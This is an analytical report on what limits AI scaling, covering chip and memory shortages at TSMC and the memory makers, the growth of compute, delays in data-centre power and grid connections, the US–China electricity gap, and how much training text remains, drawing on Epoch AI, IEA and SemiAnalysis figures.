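Chipmakers have lost money before by overestimating demand. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, carmakers expected a slump and cancelled their chip orders. When car sales recovered, other customers had taken the capacity, and unfinished cars sat on factory lots because they lacked parts worth a few dollars. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that the car industry lost $210 billion in revenue in 2021. Buyers of all kinds then began ordering the same chips twice to make sure they got enough. Chipmakers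 mistook the inflated orders for real demand and expanded, then had idle plants and heavy losses when the duplicate orders disappeared.

High memory prices have repeatedly led manufacturers to build new plants, which all opened a few years later and caused prices to collapse. CNAS counts more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and only three main ones now. Having seen what happened to the others, the remaining producers are wary of overbuilding.

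TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in both 2023 and 2024 than they had in 2022, even though ChatGPT had set off a boom in AI spending late that year. The memory makers were losing money at the time. Because a plant takes years to build, those decisions largely determined how many AI chips the industry could make in 2026, regardless of what buyers were willing to pay by then.

A chipmaker also loses less from a shortage than its customers do. It misses some sales if it builds too little, but it gets good prices for everything it makes, whereas building too much leaves it paying for idle plants. Wei said that expanding without care would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure". TSMC also keeps some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even when AI companies would pay more. The shortage strengthens TSMC's position, and in the third quarter of 2026 the company kept 66.4%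 of its revenue after paying the direct costs of production. Chen (2026) writes in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that people in the supply chain noticed the company becoming more open about its bargaining power.

### What changed between May and December

TSMC is building quickly. It has nearly 25 construction projects under way worldwide and will invest a record $60 billion to $64 billion this year, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's report on the company's October earnings call. Analysts expect it to invest about $75 billion in 2027. But most of the new capacity will not be ready soon. TSMC has brought forward the start of production at its second Arizona plant to the third quarter of 2027, and an additional 3 nm plant in Taiwan should start production in the first half of 2028. TSMC also expects to double its 2 nm output in 2027.

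In April Wei said that supply would not meet demand until 2027. By October TSMC expected supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026), an article on the Korean news site iNews24. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) gives a more guarded account of the call, in which Wei said the gap was still large but could not say whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded. On either account, supply now looks unlikely to catch up with demand in 2027.

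TSMC also said that it checks customers' orders against their finances, construction plans and access to electricity. It sent a team to the United States to check on power supplies and building sites. After these checks, it still found that demand exceeded supply. This is useful evidence that chips were a tighter limit than power in autumn 2026, although TSMC had a motive to sound confident because chip shares were falling that day over fears about AI spending. Its willingness to invest record sums suggests that it believes its own forecast.

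Money alone will not speed up the expansion much. 박 reports that chipmaking equipment is also in short supply. Elon Musk's companies have started their own chip plant project, Terafab, and TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of the capacity. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any such plant. China's chipmakers are also expanding, but they lack the capacity to supply even their own market.

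Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, a rate of 3.2 million a year. Because the newer chips are also more powerful, the compute shipped doubled over the same period, to two million H100 equivalents.

Memory makers are also investing more in 2026, but CNAS expects their new plants to take years to open. Memory was already in very short supply in December 2025, when Micron executive Manish Bhatia called the gap between demand and supply the most serious he had seen in 25 years in the industry.

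### How fast the world's compute is growing

Compute is still growing very fast despite the shortage. Epoch AI has published several growth rates, which differ mostly because they cover different quantities and periods.

| What Epoch AI measured | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of AI chips sold each quarter | 3.3 × | 2022 to 2025 |
| Compute of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 × | Since 2024 |
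| World capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 × | One year, published November 2026 |
| Tokens that users want | About 10 × | Rough estimate, May 2026 |

The first two rows measure the same thing. Epoch AI's figure of 3.3 (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1) is a trend fitted to quarterly sales, though it is often quoted as the growth of total capacity. It includes 2023, when sales of compute grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 57,000 H100-family chips in the first quarter of that year and about 422,000 in the last. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* excludes that surge and gives 2.5. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages about 3.3-fold a year.

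After a surge in sales, the total stock of chips can grow faster than sales for a while. Suppose sales are 1 unit in the first year and 6 in the second, and then multiply by 2.5 each year, to 15 and 37.5. The stock rises from 7 units in the second year to 22 and then 59.5. Its yearly growth factor falls from 3.1 to 2.7 and gradually approaches 2.5. For the stock to keep growing faster than that, sales growth would have to speed up again. Epoch AI points out that AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so accelerating chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

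It is unclear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Nvidia has begun shipping its Rubin chips but had recorded no sales of them by the end of its July quarter.

AI compute is growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, much faster than chip plants expand. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage each year. If wafer output grows by 7%, the industry has to get about 2.3 times as much AI compute from the average wafer every year to sustain that growth. It has done so by making better chips and by giving AI a larger share of the wafers, but the room to increase that share is running out. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, already brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared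 with 21% for smartphones. If TSMC gave all of its smartphone business to high-performance computing, that category would grow by about 31%, and TSMC could do this only once. This estimate is rough because a category's share of revenue can differ from its share of wafers. TSMC is also putting most of its new capacity into advanced processes, so the supply of advanced wafers will grow faster than 7%. Even so, future growth will have to come increasingly from new plants and better designs.

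Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than compute. This is because generating text depends heavily on memory speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows that arithmetic limits speed only while the chip processes the user's input, which it does in parallel. To generate each token of the answer, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters and stored data about the conversation so far from memory. Newer chips with faster memory therefore improve text generation more than their arithmetic ratings suggest.

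Long inputs greatly reduce the number of tokens a chip can produce. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could have written at the end of 2025 if all of them had been running Kimi K2.6, a large open Chinese model. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, they could have written about 20 billion tokens a second. With inputs of 128,000 tokens, which are common when an agent works through a large body of code, the total fell to about 500 million, or about 40 times fewer.

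Epoch AI estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second, so the chips could comfortably serve everyone if inputs were short but might not if they were long. Demand was growing about tenfold a year, while inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold on the trend Epoch AI used in May. At those rates, demand per unit of capacity roughly triples each year. It still roughly doubles if capacity grows 4.6-fold, the later figure.

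The growth in token counts probably overstates the pressure on chips. Epoch AI calls its estimates highly uncertain, and a small model uses far less computation per token than a large one. If users move to smaller models, the number of tokens can grow tenfold while the computation needed grows much less. Spending is a useful check because it reflects the cost of each token. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, while the compute sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Demand from the leading developers seems to be growing faster than supply, but by a much smaller margin than the token counts suggest.

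### Rental prices and other signs of relief

Many companies rent AI chips by the hour, and the price is a good test of scarcity. The H100 cost more to rent in spring 2026 than it had several years earlier, according to CNAS. It was an old product by then, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that it brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. Older chips should become cheaper to rent as better ones appear. Chips have improved by about 30% a year in performance per dollar, so the rent on a given model would have to fall by about 23% a year to keep pace with newer chips. Newer chips became more expensive too. The hourly rent for Nvidia's B200 rose almost 15%, from about $4.40 in January 2026 to $5.04 in mid-March.

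High rental prices show that working compute is scarce but not why, because the price covers the chip, the building and the electricity together. The number of chips that are unsold or idle in warehouses helps to tell the possible causes apart.

| Rents | Unsold or idle chips | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High or rising | Few | Chip production is the limit |
| High or rising | Many | Power or buildings are the limit |
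| Falling faster than chips improve | Few | Supply is catching up with demand |
| Falling faster than chips improve | Many | Demand has weakened, or makers have overbuilt |

Signs of relief would also appear earlier in the supply chain, where TSMC would return to normal maintenance and accept new orders for delivery within a year, and memory prices would fall. For logic chips, the plants due in 2027 and 2028 make 2028 a more plausible date for relief than the one Wei gave in April. Memory may take longer. Kwak Noh-jung, SK Hynix's chief executive, has said the shortage could last until 2030, and Micron's chief executive expects supply to fall well short of demand for the foreseeable future. Both companies profit from high prices and from customers who sign long contracts for fear of shortages, so their forecasts may be too pessimistic.

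The technology analyst Benedict Evans expects the shortage to pass. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, he argues that the shortage of early 2026 came mainly from a surge in one use, software development, while at least a trillion dollars of data centre investment is coming and models keep getting more efficient. He is right that demand depends heavily on programmers, and it could level off once most of them use AI agents all day. But data centre investment cannot produce more chips than the plants can make, and in October TSMC reported no sign of weaker demand.

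If demand did level off, chipmakers might not notice in time. In a shortage, customers have good reason to order more than they need, as they did during the pandemic, and chipmakers can't tell duplicate orders from real ones until customers cancel them. TSMC reduces this risk somewhat by inspecting building sites and power supplies, since it is harder to build two data centres than to order the same chips twice. But nobody can yet know whether customers will still want those data centres in 2028, when many of the new chip plants will be running.

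## Electricity and data centres: when power becomes the limit

A new chip adds compute only if a data centre has enough power to run it. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described how the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had. In 2026 the chip shortage became the tighter limit for most developers, but analysts disagree about how long that will last. It depends more on how quickly developers can get power to new sites than on what the power costs.

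### How much electricity data centres use

In 2026, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, estimated that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025 and would use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). Their consumption rose 17% in 2025, while total electricity demand grew 3% (IEA, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*). Consumption at data centres that focus on AI rose 50% that year, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

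Using 485 TWh in a year means an average draw of about 55 gigawatts (GW), and 950 TWh means about 108 GW. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, gives much higher figures of 104 GW in 2025, 132 GW in 2026 and 290 GW in 2030. This is probably partly because Gartner counts what data centres need at full load. But Gartner also expects faster growth, nearly threefold in five years, while the IEA expects a doubling. The IEA says that shortages of energy equipment and chips make faster growth unlikely in the near term, even though investment is booming. Its forecast therefore already allows for bottlenecks and understates how much power AI companies would use if they could get it.

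Three per cent of the world's electricity is a modest amount, but data centres need it in large blocks, in a few regions and at short notice, which makes it hard to supply. The magazine Works in Progress argues that the constraint in the United States is connecting so many new data centres to the grid, not a shortage of energy.

### What a grid connection involves

Transformers at power stations raise the voltage of electricity so that it can travel long distances with little loss. At the other end, a substation lowers the voltage again, and switches and circuit breakers distribute the power around the site. A developer who wants to connect a large data centre applies to the local utility, which works out whether its lines and power stations could serve the new load at the hour of highest demand in the year. If they could not, someone has to build more lines or power stations.

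Data centres can wait up to seven years for grid power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, according to CSIS. The dates utilities give are also unreliable. *US Grid Constraints*, a study by Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes utilities that promise 500 megawatts for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because transformers and breakers are not available sooner.

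New power stations also have to wait for grid connections. The median time from application to operation is roughly five years, according to *The AI race is hitting an energy wall* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article on a report by the investment bank Goldman Sachs. Proposed American power plants and batteries totalling about 2,600 GW are waiting, more than twice the grid's current capacity. Many will never be built. In PJM, the grid region that includes Northern Virginia, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects since 2020 after signing connection agreements. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues blame refused permits, late equipment and failed financing.

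Gas plants can run day and night, but the wait for a gas turbine, or for the transformer that connects a plant to the grid, has grown from about 18 months to three or four years. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues therefore expect the United States to add less than 10 GW of gas capacity a year in 2026 and 2027.

Solar farms and batteries are growing faster, each by more than 20 GW per year. Grid planners credit them with much less, because they count only the extra demand a plant lets the grid serve reliably. Demand on a sunny grid is hardest to meet around sunset, when another solar farm produces little. A four-hour battery helps a grid through a four-hour shortage, but once the grid has plenty of them, the remaining danger is a longer shortage, against which another battery adds little protection.

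Counted this way, the United States is adding barely 15 GW a year, and new factories and other users need some of it. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that the country's spare capacity, after peak demand and required reserves, is close to zero and will turn negative by 2027. PJM's latest auction already fell short, securing a reserve of 14.4% for 2027–28 against a target of 20%.

### Building a power plant next to the data centre

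Developers who cannot wait for the grid are building their own power plants. The industry calls this power "behind the meter" because it does not pass through the meter between the site and the grid. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) counted 75 GW of firm equipment orders for such plants by September, including about 20 GW from the second quarter of the year, in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* Very little of this capacity is running yet, and they expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of American computing by the end of 2026.

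Gas turbines were developers' first choice for powering data centres, but utilities want them too, and manufacturers have no free delivery slots until after 2030. Many developers have turned to reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders as a truck engine burns diesel. Twenty-two manufacturers have won large orders for off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year earlier. One of them, INNIO, plans to raise its output from 3.5 GW a year to about 10 GW by 2030. Fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas through a chemical reaction, are another option. They pollute less, so permits are easier to get. Texas approved one 560 MW proposal in less than a month.

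A site without a grid connection needs spare generators because it has no other supply when a generator fails. The IEA estimates that on-site gas plants need 30% to 70% more capacity than the demand they serve. OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, is within that range, with more than 500 engines of 4.25 megawatts each, or at least 2.1 gigawatts, for 1.4 gigawatts of computing. AI training also makes demand fluctuate rapidly. At xAI's Colossus 1, demand swung by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts, and the company installed 150 megawatts of batteries to smooth the load.

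Solar panels with batteries need no gas pipeline or emissions permit. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, recommends them as a bridge until the grid connection arrives. Running a site on them alone is harder. A circuit breaker detects a short circuit by the surge of current. Engine-driven generators deliver five to ten times their normal current into a fault, but the electronics of solar panels and batteries limit the surge to no more than about twice the normal level, so an ordinary breaker may not trip.

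| What a site may need | Wait in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Grid connection for a data centre | Often several years; up to seven in Northern Virginia |
| Grid connection for a new power plant, solar farm or battery | About five years (median, from application to operation) |
| New transmission line | Four to eight years in advanced economies |
| Large gas plant | At least four years |
| Gas turbine | Three to four years; new slots for on-site plants are after 2030 |
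| Transformer for a power plant | Three to four years |
| On-site generation of all kinds | One to two years, judging by the dates developers request |

The figure for transmission lines is an IEA estimate reported in Yew and Wen's *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (2026). The last row is the least certain, because it reflects what developers want. Leaving the grid does not avoid the wait for equipment, since off-grid plants also need transformers and switchgear. RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* finds weaknesses in the supply of electrical equipment for sites both on and off the grid.

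The IEA expects much less from on-site power than SemiAnalysis does. It forecasts 15 to 27 GW by 2030, and its satellite tracking found that developers had begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of American on-site gas projects. If suppliers deliver all 75 GW on order, and each plant has the 30% to 70% spare capacity that the IEA thinks necessary, the plants could serve 44 to 58 GW of demand. The IEA made its forecast before SemiAnalysis published this count of orders, so its upper bound of 27 GW may now be too low. But speculators placed some of the turbine orders without a site, and Holbrook and colleagues describe a growing resale market in equipment from failed projects. The total for 2030 will probably fall between the IEA's forecast and what the orders could supply.

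### Where projects stall

Project Jupiter, a campus in New Mexico that Oracle is developing for OpenAI, has met most of the possible obstacles. The original plan called for two separate gas plants, each kept just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level that triggers a much longer federal review. One plant could have emitted 521 tons, but the developer asked for a legal cap of 248.9. State regulators replied that they could not enforce a limit so close to the threshold. The developer lowered the caps, but the public sent in about 7,155 comments. In April 2026 the developer withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

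The fuel cells still need gas. The state had refused to let the pipeline cross its land, and the pipeline still had no approved route on 15 August, the contractual date for first deliveries. A week later the New Mexico Supreme Court suspended the air permit proceedings. In September Holbrook and colleagues expected gas in spring 2027 and full power in mid-2028. The Week (2026) reports in *Data centers: A physical drag on the AI boom* that Oracle has since issued a force majeure notice, a legal step to protect itself if the project is late or fails. Oracle is among the largest companies in the industry, and a lack of money did not cause the delay.

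Local opposition to data centres is growing. Mills reports that Goldman counted 86 projects that developers cancelled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026, 76 of them because of local opposition. Residents worry about electricity bills, noise, water and pollution. By April, legislators in at least 12 states had proposed moratoriums on new data centres. Goldman also estimates that developers may complete only half of planned capacity in the near term.

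Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity is Canceled*, argue that figures for cancelled capacity are a poor guide to real construction, because many announced projects never had land, finance or equipment. In Texas, developers have asked to connect more than 410 GW of large loads to a grid whose record peak is about 85 GW, and Knuhtsen and colleagues regard 311 GW of data centre requests there as phantom demand. Maine's legislature passed the first statewide data centre ban, but the governor vetoed it, and developers had planned less than 5 MW in the state. SemiAnalysis's forecast of the capacity that the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months of alarming headlines.

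Both accounts can be right, because half of all announced projects could fail without affecting the ones that were likely to open in 2026. Opposition matters more for later years, since a project can take more than four years from the purchase of land to completion. A town that turns away a developer now mostly reduces capacity around 2029 or 2030.

### Can AI companies pay for more power?

Jason Tofsky, who heads digital infrastructure investment banking at Goldman, says in the bank's October report that "power is probably the forever bottleneck." Goldman expects data centres' power demand to rise 170% between 2025 and 2030, with more than 60% of the growth in the United States. AI companies can design a new chip or model far faster than utilities can get a transmission line approved, so on this view power will repeatedly become the limit even if other shortages come and go.

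In a December 2025 newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI took the opposite view. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* summarises the newsletter as showing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The argument is that AI companies can afford much more expensive electricity than other users, and can build their own supply when the grid is too slow.

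Data-centre operators can afford to pay more for electricity because their chips cost far more. A chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts all year, including its share of cooling and other equipment, uses about 13,100 kilowatt-hours, which costs about $1,050 at 8 cents each. If the chip costs $30,000 and lasts four years, the hardware costs $7,500 a year, about seven times as much as the electricity. Doubling the price of power would raise the combined cost by only 12%. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite New Street Research, an investment research firm, which also finds that chips and servers cost about seven times as much per year as electricity.

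Newer chips use more power. S&P Global reports that Nvidia's Rubin draws up to 2.3 kilowatts, and Epoch AI estimates that GPUs account for only about 40% of a site's consumption. A site would need about 5.75 kilowatts for each Rubin, which would cost roughly $4,000 a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. But a Rubin also does far more work than older chips, so comparing electricity costs with revenue is more useful. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt site full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips brings in nearly $200 million a month. At the same price, its electricity would cost about $70 million a year, or 3% of revenue.

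Building a power plant is also affordable compared with the revenue it makes possible. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost at about $5 billion for each gigawatt of computing and calculate that a leading developer could earn it back in 20 days, assuming it sells its models' output at today's high prices. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate revenue of about $24 billion a year per gigawatt, which would cover the cost in about 76 days, ignoring other costs.

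Companies can afford the electricity, but they also need it delivered on time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt American data centre worth roughly $10 billion over its life. Doubling the price of electricity reduces that value by $441 million, while opening a year late reduces it by $550 million. An owner should therefore accept double the price to open a year earlier, and a region with cheap power but a long wait for it is a poor place to build.

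When every buyer reasons like this, the effect on total supply depends on what they buy. One developer paid 46% above the factory price, including all costs, for someone else's place in the queue for a turbine. This gets the developer power sooner but doesn't increase the number of turbines. Spending the same money on engines can increase the total supply of generating equipment, because engine makers are expanding quickly and new ones are entering the market. Ho and colleagues' argument is therefore strong for equipment that manufacturers can make more of within a year or two, but weak for turbines, pipelines, permits and skilled workers. SemiAnalysis expects American data centre construction to be 288,000 workers short in 2027.

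Companies could also get more from the existing grid, which has spare capacity for most of the year. A Duke University study described in Mother Jones (2025) found that the American grid could serve nearly 100 GW of extra demand if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.5%, in planned episodes averaging less than three hours. For the 100-megawatt site above, losing 0.5% of its output would cost about $12 million a year, far less than opening a year late. Many of Meta's AI data centres have no backup generators and already aim to run only 99% of the time, which allows for 88 hours of interruption a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexible demand could free tens of gigawatts, but they expect contracts and regulation to slow its adoption. If regulators dealt with these obstacles quickly, flexible demand would be the strongest reason to doubt that power is a lasting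 limit.

### The United States and China

Yew and Wen report that China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. That year it added more than three times France's total generating capacity. It plans to add another 1,500 GW between 2026 and 2030, or 300 GW a year, two-thirds of it renewable. The United States is adding around 50 GW a year of solar, batteries and gas combined. These figures exaggerate China's advantage in reliable power, since solar and wind farms produce well below their full capacity for much of the year, but the sixfold gap is large enough that China would still be well ahead after adjusting for this.

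American grids are running out of spare capacity, while Rui Ma, an analyst of Chinese technology, toured China's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there considered power a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025). Data centres will not change that soon. Their demand in China will more than triple to 397 TWh by 2030, according to a projection in IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S*, but that is less than 4% of what the country generated in 2025.

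The price of power matters less than either. A Chinese operator paying half the 8 cents assumed above would save about $525 per chip each year, or 6% of the combined cost of chip and power. Speed matters more, and China can add power stations and lines faster than the United States. But American developers are not slow compared with those in other democracies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large American project takes about 24 months from approval to running chips, compared with 42 in Germany, and the first phase of OpenAI's Abilene site took 13.

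OpenAI has warned of an "electron gap" with China, and Elon Musk predicts that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing power, partly because of its electricity. Both have an interest in faster permits for their own projects. But China is short of chips, so extra electricity adds little to its computing power, which is why the AI Futures Project gives little weight to China's infrastructure. Surplus power still helps a little, because it lets China use chips that need more electricity for the same work.

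China's surplus electricity would become valuable if China could buy or make many more advanced chips. China could then put them to use quickly, while an American company with the same chips might have to wait for a grid connection. The surplus does not ease China's chip shortage, but it is a reason to expect the American lead to shrink faster if that shortage ends.

### When power would replace chips as the limit

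Power becomes the limit when chip deliveries, measured in gigawatts, outrun the power that becomes ready for them:

power needed by new chips > new power ready that year + unused power from earlier years + power freed by retiring old chips

Suppose manufacturers deliver ten million chips that need 2.5 kilowatts each, or 25 GW in total. If developers get 20 GW of new power ready, free 2 GW by retiring old chips and have no other spare power, they will be 3 GW short and unable to run 1.2 million of the new chips.

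No one publishes exact figures for both sides of this comparison, but the chips' power needs can be roughly estimated. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW at full load, including cooling and other equipment. A cautious assumption is that the compute sold grows 2.5-fold a year, Epoch AI's rate for the period since 2024. Chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so the power needed by each year's new chips would grow about 1.8-fold a year. If that growth has been steady, chips sold in 2025 account for about 14 of the 30 GW, and on the same trend those sold in 2026 would need about 25 GW and those sold in 2027 about 45 GW. But CNAS puts the growth of AI compute production at more than threefold a year, and threefold growth would raise those figures to about 35 GW for 2026 and 75 GW for 2027.

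Forecasts of how much capacity developers will finish vary widely.

| Estimate | Area and period | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Power needed by new chips (calculated above) | World, 2026 | 25 to 35 |
| Power needed by new chips (calculated above) | World, 2027 | 45 to 75 |
| New data centres, SemiAnalysis | World, 2027 | 43 to 50 |
| New data centres, investor Brad Gerstner | World, 2027 | About 25 |
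| New data centres, SemiAnalysis | United States, 2026 | 21 |
| New data centres, SemiAnalysis | United States, 2030 | 84 |
| Shortfall in power, Morgan Stanley | United States, through 2028 | 9 to 18 |

If the compute sold grows 2.5-fold a year, the world will have roughly enough data-centre capacity for its new chips in 2027 if SemiAnalysis is right about construction, but chips needing some 20 GW will have nowhere to run if Gerstner is right. With threefold growth, even SemiAnalysis's forecast leaves a shortfall of at least 25 GW. The shortage of wafers and memory makes the slower growth more likely, and the evidence on construction favours SemiAnalysis. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) identifies more than 24 GW due in 2027 at just 40 campuses in an advanced stage of construction, most of them more than half finished. That alone nearly reaches Gerstner's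 total, which he described as a hunch. The paper suggests that the shortage could move to chips. But some of the new buildings will hold ordinary servers, so AI chips will have less room than the table implies.

The outlook for the United States is worse. Morgan Stanley's *Energy Markets Race to Solve the AI Power Bottleneck* forecasts that American data centres could need 74 GW by 2028, about 49 GW more than they can readily get. In March, Fortune (2026) reported the bank's net estimate of the shortfall as 9 to 18 GW, which is presumably smaller because it allows for on-site plants, converted Bitcoin mines and similar workarounds. By autumn the bank put the gap at about a third of the power its chip sales forecast would require, according to a column by Bloomberg's Chris Bryant summarised in 卜 (2026), *AI芯片越造越多，数据中心电却不够用*. TrendForce's *AI Server Boom Outpaces U.S. Grid Buildout* (2026)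 also finds that chip shipments will require more power than grids can deliver, with a gap that opens in 2026, widens by 2028 and is largest in the United States.

Much of this disagreement is about how much power data centres will generate on site. SemiAnalysis forecasts 84 GW of new American data centres in 2030 but expects the grid to add little more than 20 GW of reliable capacity that year, so most of them would have to generate their own electricity. If the IEA is right that on-site gas will reach only 15 to 27 GW in total by then, construction will fall far short of that forecast unless flexible demand makes up the difference.

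When power becomes the limit also depends on chips. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027, which would hold back chip deliveries and give developers more time to find power. TSMC's new plants should then increase output in 2027 and 2028, just as the American grid's spare capacity runs out. Chips will therefore probably remain the main limit worldwide through 2027, and 2028 is the most likely year for power to replace them in the United States. If chip output triples each year, that could happen in 2027.

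A power shortage may at first look like weak demand for chips, rather than a pile of unused ones. Cloud companies buy servers only months before a data centre opens, because they do not want hardware to go out of date in a warehouse. Nvidia seems to take the risk of a shortage seriously. It has listed shortages of land, power, buildings and capital among the threats to its results, and it is providing a $105 billion guarantee for OpenAI's rent so that the developer SB Energy can build.

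American companies short of power at home can also put their chips in other countries. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, the United States is the second most profitable of ten countries for a new data centre, but a one-year delay drops it to fifth, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. A power shortage could therefore reduce the share of the world's compute located in the United States well before it reduces the amount that American companies control.

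## Training data: how near the limit is and what can replace it

A developer with plenty of chips and power still needs training data. Until about 2024, this was mostly text from the web. Developers now also spend billions of dollars a year on practice tasks for their models, which experts help to write and software usually scores. Text and tasks can run short at different times, and extra compute makes up for a shortage of either only up to a point.

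### Why larger training runs need more text

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token of its training text. Researchers measure its errors with a number called the loss. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a trained model's loss closely follows this formula:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training text, and the other letters are constants the researchers fitted to their experiments. Adding parameters shrinks only the middle term, and the last term shrinks only if D grows. A developer with more compute should therefore increase the amount of training text along with the size of the model.

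The same research produced a rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Together these give:

FLOP = 6 × N × D and D = 20 × N, so D = √(20 × FLOP ÷ 6)

A run of 10²⁷ FLOP therefore needs about 58 trillion tokens and a model with 2.9 trillion parameters. A run of 10²⁹ FLOP uses 100 times the compute but needs only ten times the text, about 580 trillion tokens.

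The rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model. Developers often train a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, mention ratios as high as 2,000 tokens per parameter. At five times the usual ratio, training with the same compute uses about 2.2 (√5) times as much text.

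### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of the supply of training text. It uses the size of Google's index and the average length of a web page to estimate that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens of text, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. It assumes that only 10% to 40% of this text is good enough to train on and that developers can train on that text several times, which gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

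By the rule of thumb, a 10²⁷ FLOP run would need about a fifth of this stock, a run of about 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need all of it, and a 10²⁹ FLOP run would need almost twice as much as exists. A developer that had reached 10²⁷ FLOP and quadrupled its training compute every year would need the whole stock in a little over two years. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that the largest run would use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028, or about a year earlier if developers used five times the usual ratio.

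The supply has hardly changed since: Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by only 3% a year. The trend that Villalobos and colleagues fitted implies that the largest datasets would hold about 58 trillion tokens in 2026. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI and Google had stopped reporting the size of their datasets by 2024. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that good text is often so scarce that developers train on it more than once.

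Other human data would not postpone the problem for long. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens, but using all of this text would delay running out of data by only about a year and a half and would violate users' privacy on a huge scale. Villalobos and colleagues also calculated that ten million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

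### Training on the same text again

The easiest substitute for new text is another pass through the old text. Each pass teaches the model less than the one before. A formula from 2023 by Muennighoff and colleagues describes the decline:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R\* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R\*))]

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of extra passes, and R\* is a constant that depends on how quickly repetition loses its value. If R\* were 4, one extra pass would make the text worth 1.9 times as much as a single pass, four extra passes 3.5 times and sixteen 4.9 times. The multiple would stay below five however many passes were added.

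Repeating text can also make a model worse, which the formula does not allow for. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens with no limit on compute. With standard settings, models that were too large or saw the text too often began to memorise it, and their predictions on new text got worse. They prevented this by penalising large parameter values much more strongly, up to about 30 times the usual setting. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that, with unlimited compute, the standard method would need about five times as much text to match the result.

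These savings take a lot of compute. The largest model in the experiment had 140 times as many parameters as the rule of thumb recommends for so little text, and it went through the text eight times. Training it therefore took about 1,100 times the usual compute for that amount of text.

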